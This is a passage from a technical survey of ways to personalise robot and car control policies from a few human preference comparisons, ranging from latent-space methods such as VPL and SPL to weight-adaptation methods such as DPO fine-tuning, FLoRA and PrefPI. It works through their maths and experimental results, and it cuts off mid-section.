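E_h [ E_{z∼q_ψ(z|D_h)} [ log P(y | A, B, z) ] − KL( q_ψ(z|D_h) ‖ p(z) ) ]

Here y is the person's answer about A and B, and p(z) is a prior distribution over latents. The first term rewards a z that helps predict the person's answers. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior, so that it infers an unusual z only when the answers support one. If the passenger has answered only questions on which everyone agrees, the Gaussian should stay wide.

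The learned rewards need rescaling before a policy can use them. If a user's answers are perfectly consistent, multiplying all the rewards by ten fits them even better. The scale for each z then depends on accidents of training, and a policy that learns from many values of z at once may concentrate on those with the largest rewards. VPL therefore replaces each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer s to other situations s′ from the data:

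r̃(s, z) = E_{s′} [ σ( r_φ(s, z) − r_φ(s′, z) ) ]

This always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose three situations have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for one user and 0, 10 and 20 for another. Averaging over the same three situations gives 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 for the first user, and 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83 for the second. Rescaling therefore reduces the ratio between the two users' ranges from 10 to 1.6.

### A latent that scores behaviour and a latent that produces it

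Changing z in the planner of Ng and colleagues changes how the car drives, whereas changing z in VPL's reward model only changes the score that a given drive receives. The passenger's answers may therefore yield an excellent z for the reward model without changing how the car drives.

An engineer can use such a score to train a new policy for each user, which is weight adaptation. Another option is to have a frozen policy generate many plans and carry out the highest-scoring one, but this can only select among behaviours in the reachable set. Copying the reward model's z into a frozen planner wouldn't work, because the two networks learned their latent spaces separately and the same numbers mean different things in each.

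Poddar and colleagues train one policy π_θ(a|s, z) that takes the same z as the reward model. For each trajectory in a recorded dataset, they draw a random z from the prior and label every step with the reward for that z. They then train the policy on the labelled data with implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. When a new user arrives, the encoder computes z from the user's answers and the policy uses it directly. No weights change at that stage, so this is latent adaptation, but VPL requires much more preparation than the method of Ng and colleagues. It needs comparisons from many people and a round of reinforcement learning, whereas their latent space needed no preference data.

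The advantage of training the encoder to predict preferences is that z represents what users disagree about. An encoder trained to reconstruct driving may use much of its capacity to represent the type of road, but that information helps predict preferences only if road type affects users' answers.

The tests on control tasks used simulated users throughout:

| Task | What the users disagree about | Simulated users | Policy trained on the reward? |
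|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | Which goal to reach | 2, then 10 | Yes |
| Placing a box with a robot arm | Which of two places to use | 2 | Yes |
| Putting away a bowl at home | The ranking of five places | 5, then 100 | No |
| Tidying a kitchen | Sorting by function or by material | Two sorting rules | No |

In these experiments, the encoder received between 2 and 16 comparisons from each user. In the maze with two goals, an ordinary reward model averaged the users' preferences and led the policy to the wrong place. With VPL, the policy reached each user's goal about as reliably as one that was given the goal. VPL also did much better than the alternatives with ten goals and with 100 users of the household robot. Rescaling the rewards improved success in the maze, but in the box task, dividing them by their maximum worked about as well as this rescaling.

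These results show that a few comparisons can select the right behaviour from a known set, but they are weaker evidence about the passenger's problem. In the two household tasks, the robot chose the place with the highest predicted reward and used ready-made movements to get there, so no policy had to learn a particular way of moving. Even in the maze, the users wanted different destinations, which are much easier to tell apart than following distances of 2.0 and 2.6 seconds.

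The encoder also helps choose the questions. For each candidate set of N pairs, a program runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers (256 for eight pairs), then keeps the set with the highest information gain about z. The program does this once, after training, and every new user gets the same questions. Users don't have the wait between answers that a Bayesian search would require, but their later questions can't depend on their earlier answers.

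Poddar and colleagues report that the chosen questions matched the performance of random ones with half as many answers. In an appendix they report a larger reduction, from about eight answers to about two. Two answers can separate at most four groups of users, so a reduction that large is plausible for a maze with two goals but not for a population with many distinct tastes.

### When the model ignores the latent

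A model with a latent input can learn to ignore it. The encoder then returns nearly the same distribution for every user, usually the prior, and the reward model's scores no longer depend on the user. This failure, called posterior collapse, has been known for years in variational autoencoders.

Suppose half of the earlier passengers want long gaps and half want short ones. In 10% of the pairs, the two drives differ mainly in the gap, and the groups give opposite answers. In the other 90%, everyone agrees that one drive is worse, perhaps because the car brakes violently. A reward model that ignores z can predict the answers to the 90% perfectly, but on the rest it can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5. The negative log-likelihood is then ln 2, or 0.69, on each of those pairs, and the average over all pairs is 0.069.

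An encoder that identified each passenger's group would remove this loss. But z would then have to differ between the groups, and the KL term would be at least 0.69 on average. Most implementations multiply that term by a weight β (unrelated to the β in DPO). With β = 1, encoding the group would add at least 0.69 to the total loss and remove only 0.069, so the total is lower when z is pure noise. Using z can lower the total only if β is below 0.1, the share of pairs on which the groups disagree.

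The collapsed model still predicts 95% of the answers correctly, so its average accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. Poddar and colleagues saw this pattern in Pets, a language test in which two kinds of user disagree only about whether dogs are better than cats. A reward model without a latent scored 95% across all pairs but 63% on the pairs where users disagreed.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL collapses on harder data. In their dataset, simulated users judge a language model's responses by one of four criteria: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. VPL collapsed at all three values of β they tried, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. At the lowest value the KL term adds almost nothing to the loss, so the trade-off in the example can't be the whole explanation. Kim and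 Kim suggest that noisy, complicated text makes the latent unreliable early in training, so the reward model learns to rely on the text alone and the encoder then gets little useful signal. With only two criteria, VPL collapsed at the lowest β but not at the middle one, so weakening the penalty doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning or SPL, uses reversed comparisons. For each user, a program creates an imaginary opposite by exchanging the winner and loser in every pair, and runs the encoder on both sets. In a collapsed model the two outputs are the same. In a model that had learned the users' types, Kim and Kim noticed that the mean μ of the Gaussian changed sign while its log-variance ℓ stayed put. This makes sense, since the reversed answers point the opposite way but are equally informative. SPL adds a loss that encourages the pattern:

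L_guide = ½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the passenger's mean is (0.8, −0.3) and her opposite's is (−0.8, 0.3), the first part is zero. If both sets of answers give (0.1, 0.1), the first part is 1.

SPL makes two further changes. It reshapes the Gaussian through a short series of invertible steps, called a flow, so that the distribution over z can take more complicated forms:

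z_k = μ_k(z_{k−1}, c_d) + σ_k(z_{k−1}, c_s) ⊙ z_{k−1}

The encoder produces an extra vector, c for the real answers and c_swap for the reversed ones. Half their difference, c_d, changes sign when the answers are reversed and controls only the shift μ_k. Half their sum, c_s, stays the same and controls only the scale σ_k. The other change is to the reward model, where z now rescales and shifts each response's features instead of being an extra input that the network can easily ignore.

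All of SPL's results come from language models. The table gives the percentage of preferences that each method predicted correctly with Llama models of two sizes:

| Data and model size | No latent | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 3 billion weights | 57.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Pets, 8 billion weights | 60.7 | 75.3 | 100.0 |
| Two criteria, 3 billion | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| Two criteria, 8 billion | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
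| Four criteria, 3 billion | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| Four criteria, 8 billion | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

SPL avoided collapse at every value of β tested, and with four criteria it did about five percentage points better than VPL. With two criteria, about 90% of VPL's latent numbers varied between users, so VPL had not collapsed, but it predicted preferences no better than a model without a latent. A latent can apparently vary between users without containing anything useful about their preferences.

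Poddar and colleagues had reported a much larger benefit from VPL on two criteria, with 75% accuracy against 50% for a model without a latent. The two teams used different language models, and their data probably differed too, because the other team's model without a latent scored 62%. Poddar and colleagues also set the KL weight to zero in their experiment, which removes the penalty.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the reversal loss. On the larger model with four criteria, SPL without that loss still scored 62.1%, although its flow also used the reversed answers. On the smaller model, removing the loss lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. The gain also shrank when users answered few questions. With two to four pairs per user, SPL scored 58.1% and the other two methods each scored 56.9%.

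Kim and Kim suggest that their method could also work for control, but they haven't tested this. Driving data may well lead to collapse, since passengers agree about most of what makes a drive bad. The imaginary opposites are also stranger in driving. Reversing the answers of a passenger who dislikes near-misses creates one who seeks them out, and the opposite of someone who wants a gap of 2.6 seconds is someone who prefers every other gap. The loss makes the encoder reserve part of the latent space for such passengers, even though there may not be any.

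### Shared features and personal coefficients

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, do without the encoder. They assume that people judge behaviour by a common set of features and differ only in how much they care about each one. If φ(τ) is the vector of features of a trajectory, the reward for user h is

r_h(τ) = w_h · φ(τ)

A network learns φ from many people's comparisons, while each person gets a separate vector of coefficients w_h. For a new user, the method keeps φ fixed and fits only w_h by putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. This is logistic regression, which is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Unlike VPL, the method needs a small optimization for each user, but it has no KL term that would reward the model for treating everyone alike.

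The reward is linear in the features, but the features can be nonlinear in the behaviour. Suppose the shared features are the headway h and its square h². The utility of the passenger from the earlier example, −2(h − 2.6)², then has coefficients of 10.4 on h and −2 on h², apart from a constant that cancels. The model can therefore represent a preferred gap between two extremes, which DPO on the frozen policy couldn't. A passenger who prefers 1.5 seconds needs different coefficients on the same two features.

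With more features, a few answers no longer determine the coefficients. With 32 coefficients, the program can nearly always fit twenty comparisons perfectly, including any the passenger answered by mistake. Convexity doesn't prevent this overfitting, so the program has to penalise large coefficients or stop early.

Barreto and colleagues also ask how many people the training data should include. Suppose m people each answer n questions, and consider any one fixed model whose losses lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between its loss on the training data and its true average loss over the whole population is at most

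(1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18 · g · m · (W/n + B) ) ], with g = ln(2/δ)

W is the variance of the loss within a typical user's answers, and B is the variance between users' average losses. More questions per person reduce only the part that contains W. With δ = 0.05, W = 0.10 and B = 0.02, the bound gives:

| People | Answers from each | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 0.124 |
| 30 | unlimited | 0.122 |
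| 3,000 | 1 | 0.018 |

Three thousand answers from 3,000 people are far more informative about the population than the same number from 30 people. A manufacturer that wants its model to work for new users should therefore recruit more people instead of asking the same people more questions. A second bound covers the model that training selects, and adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models.

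However, training a personal model on only one answer per person would work poorly. The bound limits how misleading the training loss can be, but it doesn't make that loss low. The model needs at least several answers from the same person to learn which tastes go together.

In their experiments, which again used language, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, and simulated users who like or dislike each one. The model had to learn features from the users' comparisons. After ten answers from each of 500 held-out users, it predicted on average about 70% of the user's other preferences. When the features were learned without distinguishing between users, fitting personal coefficients to them afterwards did no better than a model with no personalisation. Separate coefficients are therefore useful during training too, because they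 let the network learn features on which users differ.

According to Barreto and colleagues, VPL had only been tested on users represented in its training data. On that easier problem, with four criteria, their linear model scored 61.6%, compared with VPL's published 61.5%, so there is no sign that the simpler design loses accuracy. They also used other reward models as stand-ins for users, training on all but one and adapting to the last with 50 comparisons. Their method matched or clearly beat the alternatives in most cases.

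Like VPL's reward model, w_h doesn't change behaviour by itself. Barreto and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 40 responses that other language models had written. They also point to reinforcement learning methods that prepare in advance for every combination of a set of features, so a policy is available as soon as the coefficients are known. They haven't yet tested w_h with these methods on a robot or car.

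### A few policies instead of one for each user

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, doubt that every user should get a personal policy. They argue that a company can't validate thousands of slightly different policies. Their example is the powered leg exoskeleton, which US regulators treat as a medical device that needs software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. They also argue that a single user's answers are too few and too noisy to support a personal model. Their method, PREC, sorts users into K groups and trains one reward model and one policy for each group.

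PREC first trains a network to predict how a robot's state will change after each action. This needs no preference labels, so mistakes in the labels can't affect the features it learns. The method then freezes the network, adds K small reward models on top, and alternates between two steps:

1. It calculates how well each reward model explains each user's labels, and assigns the user to the best one. If L_ik is the probability that reward model k gives to all of user i's labels, and ρ_k is the group's prior weight, the probability that the user belongs to group k is ρ_k L_ik / Σ_j ρ_j L_ij.
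2. It retrains each reward model on its group's labels. Users from other groups also count, with a weight of 0.05, so that a group with few members doesn't overfit.

A few labels can be enough to match a passenger to a group. Suppose two groups are equally common, and the calm group's reward model gives each of her labels a probability of 80% while the brisk group's gives 40%. After five labels, the odds that she belongs to the calm group are 2⁵ to 1, a probability of about 97%.

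The main experiment involved 30 simulated users and four simulated robots. Each user gave personal weights to three qualities, such as stability, regular gait and energy efficiency. The users labelled single clips of 50 steps as good or bad instead of comparing pairs, with 50 clips each for two of the robots and 100 each for the other two. The researchers measured the users' average satisfaction, the average among the least satisfied 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is unequal.

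PREC scored highest on all three measures for all four robots when there were three or five groups and the labels had no errors. The alternatives included one policy for everybody, a separate reward model for each user, and a modified VPL. PREC largely kept its advantage when noise altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

The modifications make this a poor test of VPL. Kim and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry likelihood with one for good and bad labels, and the comparison encoder with one that combines labelled clips. They also fixed the prior, although Poddar and colleagues had found that learning it made training more stable in control tasks. They computed each user's z once, from labels the model had trained on, so they never tested the encoder on a new person. The encoder also had to learn how tastes vary from only 30 people, whereas VPL depends on having many. The result does show that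 a company with data from 30 users should probably not start with an encoder.

The results also depended on the number of labels per user, which the researchers varied from 10 to 500 on one robot. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC did far better than separate reward models, but with 500 the separate models had the highest average satisfaction and geometric mean. With few labels, a single policy for everybody was the best or nearly the best method for the least satisfied users, so grouping people doesn't necessarily help the people an average policy serves worst. The separate models were trained from scratch. Searching the latent space of a pretrained policy might need far fewer labels, but none of the methods did this.

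How well a few policies can serve everyone depends on how many independent ways people differ. If passengers' preferred gaps are spread evenly between 1 and 3 seconds, five policies can bring everyone within 0.2 seconds of what they want, a difference most people would hardly notice. If passengers also differ independently in how they like the car to brake and change lanes, the same precision requires 125 policies, and the case for a set small enough to validate is much weaker. The simulated users had three weights that added up to 1, so they could differ in only two independent ways.

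## Adapting the weights instead

If the driving a passenger wants is outside the reachable set, only changing the weights can produce it. Changing the weights can also help when a suitable latent exists. In the headway example, the DPO loss left the car at 2.0 seconds after the passenger's first two answers, because the frozen policy couldn't change the spread of its gaps. If training can change the spread too, then with β = 1 and the passenger's utility of −2(h − 2.6)², the policy can match the DPO target exactly, with a mean of 2.3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.35. It then gives the right probability, 78%, to each of her two answers. The reference policy still keeps the mean below 2.6 seconds, but a smaller β moves it closer, to 2.4 seconds with β = 0.5.

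The extra freedom also makes overfitting easier. If the passenger's two answers are the only data, the DPO loss keeps falling as the spread shrinks towards zero around any gap between 2.2 and 3.0 seconds. After enough training, the car would hold almost exactly the same gap in all traffic. This policy has only two adjustable numbers, whereas a real one has millions or billions. Weight adaptation therefore needs a way to keep the policy near the original, and the published methods differ mainly in how they do this.

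### Full fine-tuning with DPO

Full fine-tuning lets gradient descent change every weight. If the policy's action probabilities are available, the DPO loss applies as it stands. For a diffusion policy they aren't, so the usual approximation, Diffusion-DPO, uses noise-prediction errors instead. If m_θ(τ) is the average squared error on trajectory τ, and m_ref(τ) is the error of a frozen copy of the original policy, the loss is

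L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β · ( [m_ref(τ⁺) − m_θ(τ⁺)] + [m_θ(τ⁻) − m_ref(τ⁻)] ) ) ]

The loss falls when the new policy reconstructs the winner better than the frozen copy does, and also when it reconstructs the loser worse.

The frozen copy only weakly constrains training. Pretraining has already made the winner's error small, and it can't drop below zero, but the loser's error can grow without limit. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that repeated training with this loss was unstable, because it could lower the loss by worsening the predictions for losers instead of improving those for winners. They capped the loser's contribution at 0.02 and penalised anything beyond that. The problem could be worse for the passenger, whose winning and losing drives share most of their movements, so damage to one would probably spread to the other.

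Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, fine-tuned a robot's policy for folding clothes. They first trained it on 100 demonstrations of one way to fold a garment. For each new preference, they then used 60 demonstrations of the preferred way and 60 of a way the user didn't want. They compared DPO with three variants:

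- RPO compares each winner with many losers and gives more weight to losers with similar camera images.
- KTO labels single demonstrations as good or bad, so it needs no pairs.
- RKO, their own method, combines KTO's labels with RPO's weighting.

Moletta and colleagues report that the preference losses, RKO in particular, worked better and needed fewer demonstrations than training an ordinary diffusion policy on the preferred folds alone. A demonstration takes much more effort than a comparison, but it can show the policy a fold that the policy would never have produced by itself.

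### A wheelchair that learns from takeovers

*ChairNav* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) used a DPO loss to adapt an electric wheelchair to one user without asking for any comparisons. The user took over with the joystick whenever the wheelchair did something unwelcome, which happened 1,117 times in about five hours of driving.

A takeover comes late, because dissatisfaction can build up gradually and people need time to react. The program therefore goes back over up to four seconds before each takeover. At each moment it considers, it draws a smooth curve from the wheelchair's position to the path the correction aimed for, and labels this curve as preferred to the path the policy had planned at that moment. One takeover produces several synthesized comparisons this way.

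The policy plans by choosing among 64 standard paths, called anchors. Their probabilities are easy to compute, so the DPO loss can compare the probabilities of the anchors nearest to the winner and the loser instead of using noise-prediction errors. The reference is the policy from before this stage, and training also includes an imitation loss.

Huang and colleagues held out 121 takeovers for testing and measured the average distance between the predicted path and the user's path over three seconds:

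| Policy | Error on the user's takeovers | Error on general driving |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.173 m | 0.213 m |
| Adapted without synthesized comparisons | 0.208 m | not reported |
| Adapted with synthesized comparisons | 0.161 m | 0.237 m |

The synthesized comparisons cut the adapted policy's error on the user's data from 0.208 to 0.161 m. Adaptation without them had made the policy worse than the unadapted one, so the gain over the unadapted policy is only 0.012 m, or about 7%. The error on general driving rose by 11%. The sideways error there hardly changed, so the increase probably comes from errors in how far the wheelchair travels in three seconds, which matter more for comfort than for avoiding kerbs.

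On a 1.61 km sidewalk route, takeovers fell from 55 to 28, based on one fully recorded drive with each policy. Most of the drop was in corrections to the left, which fell from 38 to 15, while corrections to the right stayed at 12. The original policy may have drifted to the right, in which case any user would have welcomed the change. On a different route of 1.9 km, the adapted policy needed 80 takeovers, or one every 24 metres.

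Huang and colleagues acknowledge that takeovers reflect both taste and the correction of faults. To reduce this mixing, they compensated for known errors in the wheelchair's steering, which lowered the share of takeovers due to such errors from 34% to 10%. But several of the remaining takeovers happened when the policy was heading for a kerb or a planter, so they had little to do with taste.

### Counting the weights in LoRA

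In LoRA, the addition to a layer's fixed weight matrix W₀ is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x, the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

If the layer has 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W₀ contains 65,536 weights. With a rank of 16, A has 16 × 256 entries and B has 256 × 16, for a total of 8,192 trainable numbers, one-eighth as many as in W₀. The reduction is greater for larger layers. With 2,048 inputs and outputs, the same rank requires 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million, or about 1.6%.

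Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted layer initially behaves exactly like the original. Later, BA can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions, but the formula doesn't limit how large BA can grow. Training 8,192 numbers in a single layer on only twenty answers still calls for early stopping or a penalty.

### Adapting the reward model

Engineers can also adapt the reward model and let reinforcement learning change the policy. Hejna and Sadigh prepared a reward model for this with MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning). Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that fit the earlier tasks, whereas MAML looks for weights that will fit each task after a small adjustment. If D_i contains the comparisons for earlier task i, and L is the Bradley–Terry loss, MAML chooses the starting weights ψ to minimise

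Σ_i L( ψ − α · ∇L(ψ, D_i), D_i )

The expression ψ − α · ∇L(ψ, D_i) gives the weights after one gradient step of size α on task i. The starting weights ψ therefore don't have to fit any task well, as long as one step on a task brings them close to weights that do.

On a new task, the program collects answers in rounds. After each round, it resets the reward model to ψ and adapts it again to all the answers so far, which worked better than continuing from the previous round's weights. Only the short distance the weights move from ψ keeps the adapted model near the original.

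The twentyfold reduction in comparisons held on most of the six new tasks, and on three of them, halving the number again made little difference. But Hejna and Sadigh had to change the questions when real people answered. The program normally chose clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, and people often could not tell those clips apart. The researchers therefore added more random questions and let people skip the hard ones.

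For the passenger, comparisons from earlier users would take the place of comparisons from earlier tasks. If her taste were very different from theirs, the prepared starting point could be a handicap. Hejna and Sadigh expect that when a new task is far from the earlier ones, training from scratch will work better than adaptation.

In FLoRA, Marta and colleagues apply LoRA to the reward model and keep the original weights frozen. They aim to prevent what they call catastrophic reward forgetting, in which the adapted model rewards the new style but no longer rewards the task. The drawer-closing robot that avoided the left side had this problem.

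The experiments covered six simulated tasks, each tested with two different numbers of preferences, ranging from 20 to 400. In all 12 cases, policies trained with FLoRA earned more of the original task reward than policies trained with a fully fine-tuned reward model. On the button-pressing task with 200 preferences, for example, the FLoRA policies earned 1,044 and the others earned 210. This is good evidence that full fine-tuning causes forgetting, although each result averages only five runs, and some results varied widely between runs.

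The evidence that FLoRA also learns the new style better is weaker. Its style score was higher (better) than full fine-tuning's in eight of the 12 cases, but in only three of the six with fewer preferences. In the drawer task with 200 preferences, FLoRA scored −94 and full fine-tuning scored −18. With few preferences, the restriction that protects the task may also slow learning of the new style.

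Another remedy besides LoRA is to mix the original comparisons back into training. This gave a higher task reward than full fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 cases, but it requires keeping the original data.

Forgetting also affected real robots. Marta and colleagues taught a four-legged robot to stay on one side of the person it was following. It succeeded in 65% of 20 trials with FLoRA and in 10% with full fine-tuning. A data-augmentation method called SURF succeeded in 75% but had four times as many near-collisions as FLoRA. They also taught a robot arm to close a drawer slowly. It pushed the drawer 2.6 cm with FLoRA and 0.05 cm with full fine-tuning, so neither method closed it completely. In these tests, a program answered the preference comparisons.

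### Editing a frozen policy's actions

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, freeze the policy and train a second network to edit its actions. Their method, PbARL, first fits a reward model to the user's comparisons. It then trains the second network, a conditional variational autoencoder, as follows:

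1. The frozen policy runs in simulation, and the program samples ten likely actions in each situation.
2. The autoencoder turns each action into an edited version.
3. The reward model ranks the edited actions.
4. Training updates the autoencoder so that its edited actions stay near the originals and their order under the frozen policy agrees with the reward model's ranking.

Two more losses keep the autoencoder's latent space regular and make its actions useful for predicting what happens next. The edits can produce actions that the frozen policy would not choose, so the reachable set does not limit them.

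Wang and colleagues use a penalty to keep edited actions close to the originals. If d is the squared distance between an action and its edited version, the penalty is d + max(0, ε − d), which equals the larger of d and ε. They set ε to 1, so the penalty stays at 1 and doesn't discourage an edit until d exceeds 1.

PbARL was tested on three simulated care tasks, such as feeding a person with a spoon, using 5,000 scripted comparisons for each of three kinds of user. It lowered the policy's success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points, while fine-tuning the policy on the same reward model lowered it by 11 to 22 points. Both methods greatly increased the preference score, but that score came from the learned reward model they were trained to satisfy, so it would not reveal mistakes in that model.

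A study with eight people avoids this circularity. Each participant answered 200 comparisons, ten after watching a real robot arm and the rest from videos, and then rated the adapted robots. Participants found the fine-tuned robot more personal than the original but no more satisfying. Wang and colleagues attribute this to lost skill, for instance when the robot didn't bring the spoon close enough to the mouth. People evidently notice such forgetting, and it can cancel the benefit of a better style. PbARL scored significantly higher than both the original and the fine-tuned robot on personalisation and satisfaction.

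### One network with a key for each user

Several people may share a car or a household robot, and they may not want each other to see their habits. In *PRoP*, the method that Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025) describe in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, each user has a key, such as a password converted to bits. A small encoder turns the key into a vector δ, which rescales the numbers entering one of the policy's layers:

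h_out = f( W · diag(δ) · h_in + b )

Here W and b are the layer's weights, and f is its activation function. The vector δ resembles a latent vector, but PRoP chooses this key arbitrarily and changes the weights until the key produces the right behaviour, instead of searching for a vector that works with fixed weights.

When given the user's key, the policy learns from the user's data. To keep the original behaviour for everyone else, it continues to learn the original task when given any other key or none. Training can't cover every wrong key, so it uses random keys and nearly correct ones.

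Each new user requires more training of weights that all users share, and a network can accommodate only a limited number of users. Christie and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, relabelling them differently for each user. Performance held steady up to about 16 users and then declined.

In the robot study, 12 people ordered sandwiches, and a robot arm assembled them using the correct key, a random key, or a key with one wrong bit. The data were orders, not preference comparisons. PRoP had a significantly lower leakage score than a conditional autoencoder. However, the score counts both cases where a wrong key produces the user's sandwich and cases where the right key fails to produce it. Only the first is a leak, so the score mixes privacy with accuracy.

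Trying wrong keys is also a mild attack. Someone with the weights could skip the password and feed in different values of δ to look for unusual behaviour, and the wrong-key tests don't measure protection against that.

The methods in this section protect the original behaviour in quite different ways:

| Method | What it trains | What it freezes | What keeps the result near the original |
|---|---|---|---|
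| Diffusion-DPO and its variants (Moletta and colleagues) | The policy | A reference copy | Errors measured against the copy |
| Takeover learning (Huang and colleagues) | The policy | A reference copy | Anchor probabilities measured against the copy, plus imitation |
| Meta-learned reward (Hejna and Sadigh) | The reward model, then a policy | Nothing | A few steps from shared starting weights |
| FLoRA (Marta and colleagues) | Low-rank matrices in the reward model, then a policy | The original reward weights | Low rank and a start from zero |
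| PbARL (Wang and colleagues) | An action editor | The policy | A penalty on large edits |
| PRoP (Christie and colleagues) | A key encoder and the policy | Nothing | The original task for every other key |
| PrefPI (Rho and colleagues) | Part of the policy | The remaining weights | Imitation of all successful attempts so far |

### Moving towards behaviour the policy rarely shows

PrefPI is meant for preferences that the original policy almost never satisfies. Rho and colleagues define a policy's effective support as the trajectories whose probability density exceeds a small threshold. This differs from the reachable set because it covers what the policy does without steering. A latent search may find behaviour outside the effective support, as in the experiments of Wagenmaker and colleagues, so producing such behaviour doesn't prove that the weights had to change.

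The method repeats four steps:

1. The current policy makes a batch of attempts, between 30 and 50 in the robot experiments.
2. The user selects the best ones, usually 40% of those that succeeded.
3. Training teaches the policy two modes. When a special marker precedes the task instruction, the policy imitates recently selected attempts. Without the marker, it imitates all the successful attempts so far.
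4. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the two modes, and the guided policy makes the next batch.

The guidance works as in a diffusion planner, and its strength w equals 1 + v in the earlier formula. Rho and colleagues use w = 5 in their main experiments. With w = 1, the policy would just imitate the selected attempts.

Imitation alone would soon yield little further improvement. For example, suppose the policy leaves an average following gap of 1.0 second, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the passenger always selects the longest 40% of gaps. The selected gaps have a mean of 1.19 seconds and a standard deviation of only 0.11. If the policy imitates them and the process repeats, each round raises the average by 44% less than the one before because the gaps vary less, so the average never gets past 1.44 seconds.

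Guidance moves the policy beyond the behavior in the selected clips. If w = 5 multiplied the first shift by five and left the spread unchanged, the average gap would reach 1.97 seconds after one round, though a real network won't follow this calculation exactly. Imitating all earlier successes also helps, because it preserves variety for the next round of selection.

Rho and colleagues prove a more limited result. Let F(u) be the fraction of the policy's attempts with utility of at most u. In a batch of N, an attempt with utility u is among the best m with probability

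g(u) = Σ C(N − 1, j) · (1 − F(u))^j · F(u)^(N−1−j), summed over j from 0 to m − 1

This probability never decreases as u rises. Ideal guidance would multiply each trajectory's probability by g(u)^w and rescale. The average utility then changes with w at a rate equal to the covariance between u and log g(u), which can't be negative. Stronger guidance therefore never lowers the average utility in this idealised setting.

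The proof doesn't explain how a policy produces new behaviour, though. A trajectory that starts with zero probability still has zero probability after multiplication. In a very large batch, g is almost 0 below the cut-off and almost 1 above it, so raising it to the fifth power changes very little. The large shifts must depend on how the network generalises when guidance takes it outside its training data, and only experiments can show how well that works.

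The method worked well on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cube and put it on a plate. The pretrained policy, a large model called π0.5 that follows written instructions, never succeeded at first, so Rho and colleagues trained it on 100 demonstrations before collecting preferences.

| Preference | Change | Attempts judged |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the cube higher | From 10.7 to 19.8 cm | 150 |
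| Finish sooner | From 19.8 to 10.8 s | 150 |
| Throw the cube farther | About 4.5 times as far | About 420 |

The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds. Progress slowed down, however. Another 150 attempts raised the carrying height by only 0.6 cm.

In simulation, the robot finished tasks 25% to 38% faster after 400 attempts, pushed a plate 106% farther after 200, and carried a bowl 65% higher after 320. However, Rho and colleagues elsewhere describe the bowl's height rising from about 15 to 37 cm, which would be an increase of more than 100%. The largest shifts lowered the success rate by 20% to 30%. About half of the total shift came in the early rounds, when success was still above 90% in most experiments, so stopping early would avoid much of this drop.

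Success dropped much further, to roughly 30%, in a simulated lifting task where the original attempts were nearly identical. A controlled test suggests that this lack of variety contributed to the drop. Rho and colleagues trained two policies on 100 demonstrations each, with carrying heights centred on 15 cm. When the demonstrations ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm, PrefPI reached about 24 cm with more than 85% success. When they ranged from 14 to 16 cm, it reached about 20 cm with about 50% success. Methods that change the weights are therefore still limited by their pretraining data, and nearly identical demonstrations would make a preference hard to satisfy with either these methods or latent space search.

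Among methods that change weights, PrefPI produced the largest shifts on two of three tasks with the same number of labels. Repeatedly imitating the selected attempts hardly moved the policy, much as in the headway calculation, and DPO moved it less than PrefPI. On the lifting task, learning a reward model and then using reinforcement learning produced a larger shift and a higher success rate, but needed about twice as many attempts. When the goal was just to succeed more often at something the policy could already do, guidance was unnecessary, and plain imitation slightly outperformed PrefPI on two of three tasks.

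The number of labelled attempts understates the work a user would have to do. There are about 4.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 20 attempts from 50, so identifying the best 20 through pairwise comparisons takes at least 46 answers, even if the user makes no mistakes. Three rounds take at least 138, about seven times the passenger's limit. Someone also has to mark which attempts succeeded. In the simulated π0.5 experiments, training changes 467 million weights, or 13.7% of the model. Storing them for one user at two bytes each would take about 0.9 GB, whereas a 16-number latent would take 32 bytes.

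The preferences in these experiments were also simple, and in simulation a program did the ranking. Each preference concerned a single measured quantity, such as height or speed, and more was always better. The passenger, however, wants a gap of 2.6 seconds, not the longest gap possible. If guidance made the gap too long, her next selection would favour shorter gaps and could shorten it again, but each correction would require another round of judgments.

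## Latent and weight adaptation compared: sample efficiency and overfitting

Freezing the policy limits which behaviors the passenger can get, while changing its weights makes it easier to overfit to her few comparisons. Which problem is worse depends partly on how many comparisons she makes, so neither approach is better in general.

### Two sources of error

Let J(π) be the passenger's average utility when policy π drives. Let π* be the best policy that any weights could produce, π_R the best policy in the reachable set, and π̂ the policy that a latent search actually finds. Her loss then has two parts:

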